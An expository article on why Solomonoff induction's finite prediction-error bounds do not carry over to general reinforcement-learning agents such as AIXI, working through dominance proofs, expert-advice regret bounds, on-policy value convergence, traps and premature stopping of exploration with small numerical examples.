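# Why the guarantees of sequence prediction fail for general agents such as AIXI, and what ergodicity assumptions restore

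## Predictors, agents and the parts of a guarantee

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory for predicting a sequence of data from an unknown source. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, makes predictions in the same way and uses them to choose actions that bring in reward. If some computable probability distribution generates the data, Solomonoff induction's total expected error is guaranteed to stay below a finite bound, however long the sequence runs. No comparable bound holds for AIXI, because its actions affect both what it observes and which situations it can still reach.

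A predictor is like a weather forecaster who announces every evening a probability of rain for the next day. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, and she sees the next day's weather whatever she predicted, so each mistake comes with data that help correct it. An agent is like a ship's captain who picks a course every morning. He learns only about the waters he sails through, today's course determines which ports he can reach tomorrow, and some courses wreck the ship. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls settings like the forecaster's passive and those like the captain's active.

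### The forecaster's mixture

The forecaster begins with a hypothesis class M, a finite or countable list of probability distributions over sequences. She assumes that one of them, the true hypothesis μ, generates the data, but she does not know which. She gives each hypothesis ν a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, with all the weights summing to one, and predicts with the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

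where x is any finite run of observations and the sum runs over every ν in M. This average is the Bayesian mixture. Once she has seen x, Bayes' rule changes the weight of ν to w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight at the expense of the rest.

Suppose she has only two hypotheses and starts with a weight of one half on each. Under the wet hypothesis the chance of rain is 0.9 every day, and under the even hypothesis it is 0.5. Three wet days in a row have probability 0.729 under the wet hypothesis and 0.125 under the even one. If the first three days are wet, the weight of the wet hypothesis therefore rises to about 0.85, and she gives rain on the fourth day a probability of about 0.84.

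Solomonoff induction applies this recipe to the far larger class of all distributions that a computer program can compute. The class also contains "semimeasures", whose probabilities may add up to less than one because a program can run forever without printing its next symbol. The weights are based on simplicity, which is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. A universal prior gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight, and the usual choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe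 starts with a weight of roughly one millionth.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two old principles in this construction. The weights are all positive, following Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and shorter programs get larger weights, following Ockham's preference for the simplest hypothesis. The construction doesn't specify which universal machine to use. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a different machine changes K, and with it the bound on prediction errors, only by a constant. The effect of the machine on AIXI has no such limit.

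Ray Solomonoff published the theory in papers in 1964 and 1978. He arrived at the mixture differently, through the probability that a universal machine prints x when its input is a series of coin flips. This probability equals the weighted average up to a constant factor. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the theory stayed at that stage for more than 20 years, until work on AIXI began.

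### Environments, policies and value

An agent such as the captain takes an action aₜ at step t and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) of the next percept from the history and the latest action. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action, or its probability, from the history. The next percept can depend on any part of the history, so a course that the captain chose in his first week may still affect what happens ten years later.

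Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an infinite sum of them can diverge, so the theory discounts them. It multiplies the reward at step t by a weight γₜ, chosen so that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The value of π in ν after history h is then the expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …),

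where E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h onwards. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, such a policy always exists.

Discounting also settles how far ahead an agent has to plan. The effective horizon for a small tolerance ε is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε. An agent that ignores everything beyond it misjudges the value of a policy by no more than ε. The horizon depends heavily on the discount, as three of the cases that Leike tabulates show:

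| Discount | Weight of step t | Effective horizon at step t | Example with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1/m up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up | 99% of the remaining steps |
| Geometric | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | log ε / log γ, rounded up | 459 steps at any age, for γ = 0.99 |
| Power | t^(−β), with β above 1 | about (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1) · t | about 99t steps, for β = 2 |

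Under a geometric discount, the usual choice in practice, the captain looks equally far ahead all his life, whereas under a power discount he looks further ahead as he ages. Several results about agents hold under only one of these discounts.

Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, assumes a much narrower class of environments. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the latest observation, known as the state, contains everything in the history that is relevant to what comes next. The captain faces an MDP if his position and today's weather are all he needs to know. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), there is still an underlying state that changes with each action, but the agent sees only percepts that depend on it. The captain faces a POMDP if he is in fog and has to work out his position from soundings. Any environment can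 be described as a POMDP by treating the entire history as the state, but then there are infinitely many states and none of them recurs. An agent meant for every computable environment therefore cannot assume the Markov property, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions this in explaining why it is difficult to prove objective optimality or convergence for such agents.

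A trap is a situation, reachable by some action, from which the agent can never regain the reward it could have achieved earlier. The reef is an example. Ergodicity assumptions, which vary in strength, exclude traps. Video games, which are often used to test learning agents, mostly lack them. An agent that loses an Atari game starts again, as Leike observes, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be destroyed before it can learn from the mistake. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over time relative to a stated comparison policy, often one that uses knowledge of μ from the start. For a forecaster, regret is her extra prediction loss relative to a rival who knows μ.

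### AIXI

By the end of the twentieth century, two separate theories covered parts of the captain's problem. Sequential decision theory, dating from the work of John von Neumann in the 1940s and Richard Bellman in the 1950s, gives the best policy for an agent that already knows its environment. Solomonoff's theory handles unknown sources, but only for a predictor that observes without acting. Hutter combined the two in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) and developed the resulting theory at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

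The idea fits in a sentence. Take the optimal policy for a known environment, and where the formula calls for the true environment μ, put in the universal mixture ξ. This ξ averages environments instead of sequences, with the agent's actions as inputs to each of them, and its weights are again 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. For an agent that plans up to step m, it chooses

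aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

Here the brackets after each max and Σ contain the quantity it ranges over, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum. An agent without a last step uses the limit as m grows.

The formula alternates between maximizing over actions and averaging over percepts, weighted by their probabilities in ξ, because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts. Hutter stresses in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that these steps must be in chronological order. Suppose the captain will see a lighthouse signal tonight that marks either the north or the south channel as clear, with equal probability, and must pick a channel tomorrow. The clear channel gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The maximum over tomorrow's action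 is inside the average over tonight's signal, so he can pick the clear channel whichever signal he sees, and the plan has value 1. If the maximum were outside the average, he would have to choose before seeing the signal, and the plan's value would be one half.

Because of this nesting, the value of an action includes the benefit of what AIXI learns from it. An action that earns no reward now can still have the highest value if its percept will allow better choices later, so AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. But AIXI computes these values using the mixture ξ, so it explores only as far as exploring increases expected total reward under ξ.

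The mixture matters in another way too. The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in all the environments of the class, each counted with its current weight:

V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h),

where w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after Bayes' rule has taken account of h. AIXI maximizes this average. What it can expect to collect in the world is V(π, μ, h), a single term of the sum, and μ may have a very small weight. Nothing in the definition forces the two to be close.

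AIXI is also incomputable. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this its major drawback and constructs a reduced version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t and needs computation of order t · 2^l. He described AIXI itself as computable in an asymptotic sense. Leike later proved that it is not, since no procedure that keeps revising its answer is sure to settle on AIXI's action, although such procedures do exist for policies whose value is within any fixed ε of AIXI's. Incomputability is a separate problem from the one at issue here, because even if the captain had a machine that instantly printed AIXI's next action, it would still be open whether he should follow it.

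### Four questions for any guarantee

Claims about AIXI have often been generous. Hutter's 2000 report offered "strong arguments" that the model behaves optimally in any computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AIXI inherits the optimality guarantees of Solomonoff induction, which it describes as the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments. That guarantee is about prediction, and a captain who has lost his ship on a reef could still satisfy it by forecasting every wave correctly. One can judge how useful a guarantee is to an agent by asking four questions about it.

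1. Over which class does it hold? The answer may be MDPs with a known number of states, or a finite list of candidate environments, or everything computable. A proof for small MDPs does not carry over to environments with long memories, and the larger the class, the less any single policy can achieve throughout it.

2. Against which comparison? The demanding standard is the policy that is optimal in μ. Others are much easier to meet. AIXI has the highest average value under its own prior by definition, so a theorem to that effect does not show that it will do well in any particular environment.

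3. Counted from the start, or from wherever the agent has ended up? Say the captain would earn 1 a day in open water, runs aground on the first morning, and earns 0 from then on. After 100 days his regret against a captain who kept clear of the reef is 100. Compared with the best that anyone could do from his present position, he loses nothing at all, since every policy earns 0 there.

4. After how many steps? Many theorems concern only the limit, and they hold just as well for an agent that wastes its first million steps. A bound on the number of steps at which the agent falls short by more than ε is a much stronger promise, provided that the bound is smaller than the agent's lifetime.

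## Proving the guarantee for sequence prediction

The total error of Solomonoff induction stays finite because every error counts against a fixed limit, which depends only on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The simplest version of the argument doesn't use probabilities.

### A vote among a million sequences

Suppose the forecaster knows that the coming record of wet and dry days will match one of 2^20 candidate sequences, a little over a million, but not which one. Every evening she forecasts the next day's weather by majority vote among the candidates that have been right so far. The day after, she crosses off the ones that were wrong.

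Whenever her forecast is wrong, the majority was wrong too, so she crosses off at least half of the remaining candidates. After m errors, at most 2^20/2^m remain. She never crosses off the true sequence, so at least one always remains and m cannot exceed 20, however long she forecasts. A forecaster who followed one surviving candidate until it failed, and then picked another, could make more than a million errors.

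This procedure is the Halving algorithm. Nick Littlestone used it in 1988 to prove limits on the number of mistakes a learner makes, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024). *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) shows that the limit is log₂ N for any finite class of N hypotheses. The limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur. If all the hypotheses agree for ten years and then diverge, the learner's first mistake may come in the eleventh.

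### From dominance to a bound on total error

A probabilistic hypothesis is harder to rule out. The even hypothesis, which gives rain a 0.5 chance every day, is compatible with any weather. The Bayesian mixture ξ therefore lowers the weights of hypotheses instead of deleting them, so the proof has to track the weights.

The sum that defines ξ has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For the true hypothesis μ this gives

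ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x.

This property is called dominance. In the earlier example, where two hypotheses each have a weight of one half, ξ assigns three wet days a probability of 0.427, which is more than half of the 0.729 that the wet hypothesis assigns them.

Now divide by ξ(x) and w(μ), and take logarithms. For every string that μ can produce, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most ln(1/w(μ)). What holds for every string also holds on average, so

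Dₙ = E[ln(μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ))] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)),

where E is the expectation when μ generates the data. The length n does not appear on the right-hand side.

The next step breaks Dₙ up into days. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on the symbols before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. This is the chain rule:

Dₙ = E[d₁] + … + E[dₙ], with dₜ = Σ(a) μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · ln(μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / ξ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁)).

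The quantity dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities for step t and the forecaster's. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so an accurate forecast at one step cannot cancel out an error at another.

It remains to get from divergences to ordinary errors. Let sₜ be the squared error at step t, the sum over all symbols a of (μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − ξ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁))², and let δₜ be the sum of the same differences without their signs. If both sets of probabilities add up to one, the positive differences add up to δₜ/2 and the negative ones to −δₜ/2, so the squares cannot add up to more than δₜ²/2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, puts δₜ²/2 at no more than dₜ. Hence sₜ ≤ dₜ, and adding up all the steps gives the guarantee:

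E[s₁] + E[s₂] + … ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

*Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Hutter) proves it along these lines for any finite or countable class that contains μ. The current textbook on the subject, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), also has the inequalities between squared error and divergence.

In the two-hypothesis example, the total budget over all evenings is ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose the wet hypothesis is true. On the first evening, the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 when the true chance is 0.9. Her squared error is 0.08 and the divergence is 0.116, so this evening uses about a sixth of the budget.

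The vote among a million sequences is a special case in which each candidate has weight 2^(−20) and the forecaster names whichever symbol is more likely under ξ. Each error at least halves the probability ξ assigns to the true sequence so far. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^(−20), so she again makes at most 20 errors.

The proof needs μ to have positive weight, but a smooth prior over a continuous parameter, such as an unknown fixed chance of rain, gives each value zero weight. For well-behaved classes with d such parameters, *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a bound that grows with the number of steps n as (d/2) ln n. The bound no longer stays finite as n grows, but it grows very slowly. With one parameter, the (d/2) ln n term is only about 4.6 after 10,000 days.

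### The size of the budget

The universal prior gives the true distribution μ the weight w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. The total squared error of Solomonoff induction is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.693 K(μ).

If the shortest description of a weather process has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 693. The expected number of days with a squared error above 0.01 is then at most 693/0.01, or about 69,300. With two possible outcomes, a squared error of 0.01 means that the forecaster's chance of rain is off by about 7 percentage points. The bound therefore allows larger errors on about 190 years' worth of days, which need not come at the start. It is finite and holds for every computable process, but it can exceed the number of days in a forecaster's career.

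Some authors count the squared error of only one of the two symbols, which halves the constant to about 347 in this example. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state Solomonoff's theorem in that form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*.

Hutter shows that a better prior could not shrink the budget much. Any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant, and for most truths a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. For example, any forecaster gets half of the first 1,000 bits wrong on average over all the sequences that begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros.

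The theorem bounds the expected total, but totals far above the bound are also unlikely. Hutter gives a version for the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total distance exceeds ln(1/w(μ)) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). For the 1,000-bit process, a total above 713 has a probability of less than one in 20,000.

There is no comparable guarantee for any particular day. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that endlessly repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows for hundreds of thousands of errors, although anyone who has seen the picture twice knows what comes next. He therefore adds a bound on future errors, which depends on the number of bits needed to describe μ given the data so far. That number is small after a single picture. Individual predictions can still be odd. After n sunrises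 in a row, Solomonoff induction gives a day without sunrise a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description, so the probability is higher on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day nearby.

The bound extends to decisions based on the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and loses between 0 and 1 depending on her decision and the weather. She chooses the option with the lowest expected loss under ξ. A rival who knows μ has a total expected loss of L. Hutter proves that her total expected loss exceeds his by at most 2D + 2√(L · D), where D is at most ln(1/w(μ)). If μ has 1,000 bits and the rival's expected loss is 1,000,000, hers is at most about 54,000 higher, or about 5%. If his is 0, hers is at most 1,386.

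No computer program can match this guarantee for all computable processes. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short form of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor's squared error is at least one half at every step, so its total error is infinite. The universal mixture avoids this problem only because it is incomputable.

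### Changing the universal machine

K(μ) depends on the universal machine that runs the programs, so the budget does as well. The invariance theorem limits the effect. For suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program of some length c that makes U imitate V, just as a Python program can run LISP programs. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts.

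Not every universal machine is suitable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes one that can run any program, but only if the program is written as a row of ones whose length encodes it. A 20-bit program may need around a million ones, and the extra length grows as programs get longer, so no constant bounds it.

For suitable machines, switching from one to another adds at most c · ln 2 to the bound on total error, where c is the length of the interpreter in bits. A 300-bit interpreter raises the bound for the 1,000-bit process from 693 to at most 901. A 10,000-bit interpreter can raise it to about 7,600, nearly all of which is due to the choice of machine. The constant therefore matters little when it is small compared with K(μ) and there is plenty of data, but it dominates when the true process is simple or the sequence is short. Hutter concedes that predictions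 can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

The constant c is fixed for any two machines, but no upper limit covers all pairs. How large it is in practice is a matter of judgement. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, but the theorem does not exclude unreasonable ones. According to *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), for any two strings of different complexity, one can construct a universal machine that reverses which of them counts as simpler. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that a poor choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

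Hutter proposes giving the forecaster all existing scientific knowledge before the sequence to be predicted. The combined record is then much longer than any natural interpreter, so the choice among natural machines matters less. In sequence prediction, then, the choice of machine affects how long learning takes but doesn't prevent it, whereas AIXI has no such guarantee.

### Approximate mixtures and partial patterns

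The exact mixture ξ is incomputable, so using the guarantee in practice depends on whether it holds for approximations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor ρ that approximates ξ, as a trained neural network might. It measures the gap by η, the total KL divergence between ξ and ρ in bits, averaged over data that ξ generates. The total squared error in μ then stays finite, but its bound gains a term of order η/w(μ).

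That term can be very large. For a hypothesis with weight 2^(−20), the exact mixture has a total squared error of at most 13.9, but with a gap of only a thousandth of a bit, Li and Teng's bound is about 1,170. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the extra term is of order η · 2^1000, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

They also show that one cannot do much better in the worst case. Let ρ copy ξ except after one string to which ξ assigns a very small probability q, and there let ρ assign probability 1/2 to each outcome for the next N steps. This adds at most q · N bits to the gap, because data drawn from ξ begin with that string only with probability q. But if the true sequence begins with it, ρ predicts badly N times in a row. The proof uses dominance, which ξ has on every string, whereas a predictor that is close to ξ only on average can lose it on the strings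 produced by a true distribution with low prior probability. When Li and Teng average over true distributions drawn from the prior, the extra error is only of order η, so an approximate predictor may do very well on typical problems and still have no useful guarantee on an unusual one.

Another limitation is that μ has to describe all of the data. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider the task of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a distribution that generates realistic films is not, and the standard bound includes the complexity of both. A simpler example is a bit sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the others follow no rule.

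Earlier work had shown that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the bits that such a pattern fixes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give convergence rates. For some computable patterns, the sum of the errors on the fixed bits grows without limit, though very slowly. The sum of the squared errors is finite, and its bound is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, as in the film example, the bound is only polynomial in the length of the rule. It is not known whether the exponential bound for general patterns can be lowered.

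*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) allows even vaguer hypotheses. A hypothesis might specify only that the chance of at least one wet day in the coming week lies between 0.6 and 0.8, without giving a probability for any single day. The predictor consults a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. If the hypothesis holds, the predictor's probability of at least one wet day in the coming week approaches that range with probability one.

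### Forecasting without a true hypothesis

The results so far assume that some hypothesis in the class is true of at least part of the data. Dominance also gives a bound without that assumption. Suppose a forecaster who predicts with ξ incurs a loss of −log₂ p whenever an outcome occurs to which she gave probability p. Her total loss on a sequence x is then −log₂ ξ(x), and that of a hypothesis ν is −log₂ ν(x). Sterkenburg shows that, by dominance, her loss exceeds that of ν by at most log₂(1/w(ν)), on every sequence and for every ν in the class. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, her loss is at most 20 bits more than that of the best one, even if all of them are wrong.

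Unlike this logarithmic loss, most losses of practical interest lie between fixed limits. The usual approach for those is prediction with expert advice. Each day, N experts give their probabilities of rain, and the forecaster announces a weighted average. Everyone then has a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between the forecast and the outcome. An expert whose total loss so far is ℓ gets the weight e^(−ηℓ), where η is now a learning rate that the forecaster chooses.

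The proof again compares a total weight with one of its parts. The weights initially add up to N. After T days their sum is at least e^(−ηB), where B is the loss of the best expert, because that expert's weight is part of the sum. On the other side, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that each day changes the logarithm of the sum by at most −η times the forecaster's loss that day, plus η²/8. Adding up the days and rearranging gives

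forecaster's loss − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). The result comes from the 2006 book *Prediction, Learning, and Games* by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, and *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it in this form.

For 10,000 days and 2^20 experts, the regret is at most about 263, or 0.026 a day. The majority vote made only 20 errors with as many candidates, but it required one of them to be perfect. Without that assumption, the bound grows with the square root of time, although the average regret per day still goes to zero. Setting η also requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) removes this requirement by letting η shrink over time, and the regret is then at most √(T ln N), or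 about 372 in this example. For an infinite list of experts with prior weights, *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound with ln(1/w) in place of ln N, so the prior has the same role as it does for the mixture.

Which guarantee is stronger depends on which failure one wants to rule out. Hutter points out that the expert bounds hold for every sequence, while his own hold only in expectation and only for μ in the class. But his bounds compare the forecaster with the best possible predictor, whereas the expert bounds compare her only with the experts on her list, all of whom may be bad.

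### What the setting contributes

These guarantees also depend on three features of the forecaster's situation that are easy to overlook because the weather has them automatically.

Before proving his loss bound, Hutter assumes that predictions do not alter the data. The forecaster and the rival who knows μ therefore face the same weather, and their losses differ only because of their decisions. If forecasts affected the weather, the expert inequality would still hold for the days that occurred. But the best expert's loss on those days would no longer be the loss the forecaster would have had by following that expert from the start, because different forecasts would have led to different weather.

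*Every step tests every hypothesis.* Whatever she predicted, the forecaster can check the day's weather against all the hypotheses, including those she gave little weight. The majority vote needs this to eliminate half of the candidates after an error, and the expert method needs it to calculate the losses of all N experts every day. If two hypotheses agree about tomorrow, tomorrow's weather can't distinguish them, but the forecast doesn't depend on which is right. When they disagree, the weather provides evidence for one over the other.

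*An error causes loss in only one step.* A wrong forecast adds at most 1 to the total loss and doesn't change the opportunities available the next day. A limit on the number of errors therefore also limits the total loss. The forecaster with a million candidates loses at most 20, whether her errors come in the first month or thirty years later.

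## Trying the same proof on an agent

The prediction proof applies almost unchanged to an agent if we ask only how well it forecasts the results of its own actions. Suppose a fixed policy π, which may be AIXI's, acts in the true environment μ. At every step, π adds an action to the history and μ adds a percept. The history is therefore a single random sequence, like the forecaster's record of wet and dry days.

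### Forecasts along the agent's own path

Write μ^π(h) for the probability of the history h when π acts in μ. It is a product with one factor for each action and one for each percept:

μ^π(h) = π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) · …

Every other environment ν gives a product of the same form, with the same factors for the actions. The mixture ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν^π(h) is again at least as large as any one of its terms, so

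ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ^π(h).

This is dominance, and the rest of the proof follows as before. Both distributions take the actions from π, so the actions add nothing to the divergence between them. Hutter calls them "pure spectators". The total expected squared error of the agent's percept forecasts is therefore at most ln(1/w(μ)), however long the agent acts. The policy doesn't have to be computable, because its factors cancel.

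An agent needs more than good forecasts of the next percept, because the value of a policy depends on the whole future, and small errors in one-step forecasts can add up to a large error over many steps. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under dominance, the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ^π and μ^π give to any future event, however distant, goes to zero with probability one as the history grows. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions.

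This follows from how the ratio ξ^π(h)/μ^π(h) behaves. When μ generates the percepts, the ratio's expected value after the next step equals its current value, so it is a martingale. A nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one, and dominance keeps this one from falling below w(μ). Each new stretch of history multiplies the ratio by the probability ξ^π assigned to that stretch divided by the probability μ^π assigned to it, so once the ratio has settled, the two probabilities must nearly agree.

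Value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the values of π under the two distributions differ by no more than the largest difference in probability. Leike concludes that, for every policy π and every μ in the class,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability one when π acts in μ.

This result is called on-policy value convergence. A weaker version, Theorem 5.36 in Hutter's 2005 book, gives convergence in mean. Neither version gives a number of steps after which the agent's estimate is accurate.

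The discount matters for predictors that don't dominate the truth. Leike discusses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of rain from the share of wet days so far. It learns to forecast the next few days for any fixed chance of rain, but it can't match the probabilities of all events in the infinite future. When the effective horizon is bounded, as it is under a geometric discount, good forecasts of the next few percepts are enough for values to converge. Under a power discount, the horizon keeps growing, so this argument no longer works.

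### The policies that the agent does not follow

Hutter wrote that the convergence of ξ to μ "gives hope" that AIXI's actions would approach those of an agent that knows μ. He also recognized that it isn't enough to prove this. To see where the proof breaks, let π* be the optimal policy in μ and π^ξ be AIXI's policy. After a history h, AIXI falls short of the best achievable value by V(π*, μ, h) − V(π^ξ, μ, h), which splits into three differences:

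1. V(π*, μ, h) − V(π*, ξ, h), the error in AIXI's estimate of the optimal policy
2. V(π*, ξ, h) − V(π^ξ, ξ, h), the advantage of the optimal policy under AIXI's own beliefs
3. V(π^ξ, ξ, h) − V(π^ξ, μ, h), the error in AIXI's estimate of its own policy.

The second difference is never positive, because AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value in ξ. The third goes to zero by on-policy convergence. No similar guarantee applies to the first. On-policy convergence would make ξ's estimate of the value of π* accurate on histories that π* produces, but π^ξ produced h.

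A forecaster deciding whether to carry an umbrella doesn't have this problem, since she judges both options with the same forecast of tomorrow's weather.

Suppose instead that a captain can take a northern or a southern channel every day. He knows the northern channel earns 0.5 and has two hypotheses about the southern one, that it earns 0 and that it earns 1. As long as he sails north, both hypotheses give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and the ratio between them never changes. After a thousand trips north, his forecasts are perfect, but he has learned nothing about the southern channel. Leike's general point is that an agent learns the value of the actions it takes, but not of counterfactual actions, the ones it doesn't take.

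The agent may then learn the truth too late to use it, or never learn it.

### A first action with permanent effects

Hutter's "HeavenHell" example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In environment μ₁, the agent's reward is 1 at every step if its first action is 1, and 0 at every step if its first action is 0. Environment μ₀ is the same, but with the two actions swapped. Later actions have no effect in either environment.

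If both environments start with a weight of one half, ξ gives each possible first reward a probability of one half. The divergence at that step is ln 2, which equals the bound ln(1/w(μ)) on the total divergence. The first reward identifies the true environment, and every later forecast is exactly right.

Hutter considers policies that choose their first action deterministically, and each of them earns no reward in one of the two environments. Randomizing helps only a little. If a policy starts with action 1 with probability p, its value is p in μ₁ and 1 − p in μ₀, so it is at most one half in at least one of them. The optimal value is 1 in both. Over a million steps, the agent's expected regret in the worse environment is therefore at least 500,000, even though its forecasting error is only one bit.

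Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class, its average reward over a lifetime of m steps approaches the optimal average as m grows. No policy is self-optimizing for this pair. The failure comes from the class rather than the Bayesian mixture, since Hutter also proves that whenever some policy is self-optimizing for a class, the policy with the highest value in the mixture is self-optimizing too.

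In the three-part split, AIXI's estimate of the optimal policy's value is off by one half before the first action, because the value is one half under ξ but is actually 1. After the first reward, all three differences are zero, even if the agent chose wrongly, because no later action can change its rewards.

Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. The agent's bad start then counts as one error rather than m, which he considers fairer because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a reasonable way to judge the agent's skill, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses when one early error affects the rest of its life.

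*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) identifies traps as the difficulty in active learning for countable classes of environments. An agent that doesn't know μ will inevitably take some wrong actions early on, so guaranteeing the best possible long-run reward requires environments where the agent can recover from these mistakes. The paper's value-stability condition is one way to require this.

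### Exploration that stops too soon

Even in a forgiving environment, an agent can settle for a poor action while a better one remains available at every step. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example simple enough to work out by hand.

Action 0 always earns 0.5. Action 1 earns 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards, but the agent doesn't know i. It gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 always earns 0. It spreads the other half over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, giving each i a weight of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)). The discount is geometric with γ = 0.9, and steps are numbered from 0.

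An agent that always takes action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0, and keeps to it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it finds a reward of 1 at every step. Otherwise it loses the first reward and earns 0.5 from then on, which is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. The value of the plan is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.45 = 0.5875.

Trying once is therefore better than never trying, and the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

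Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and earns 0. This rules out every i up to 100. The hypothesis that action 1 never pays now has a weight of 102/103, and all the remaining ones share 1/103. Even if another try were certain to succeed under every one of these, its value would be at most

(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 available from action 0. Waiting doesn't help either, since the weights stay the same while the agent takes action 0. It therefore never tries again.

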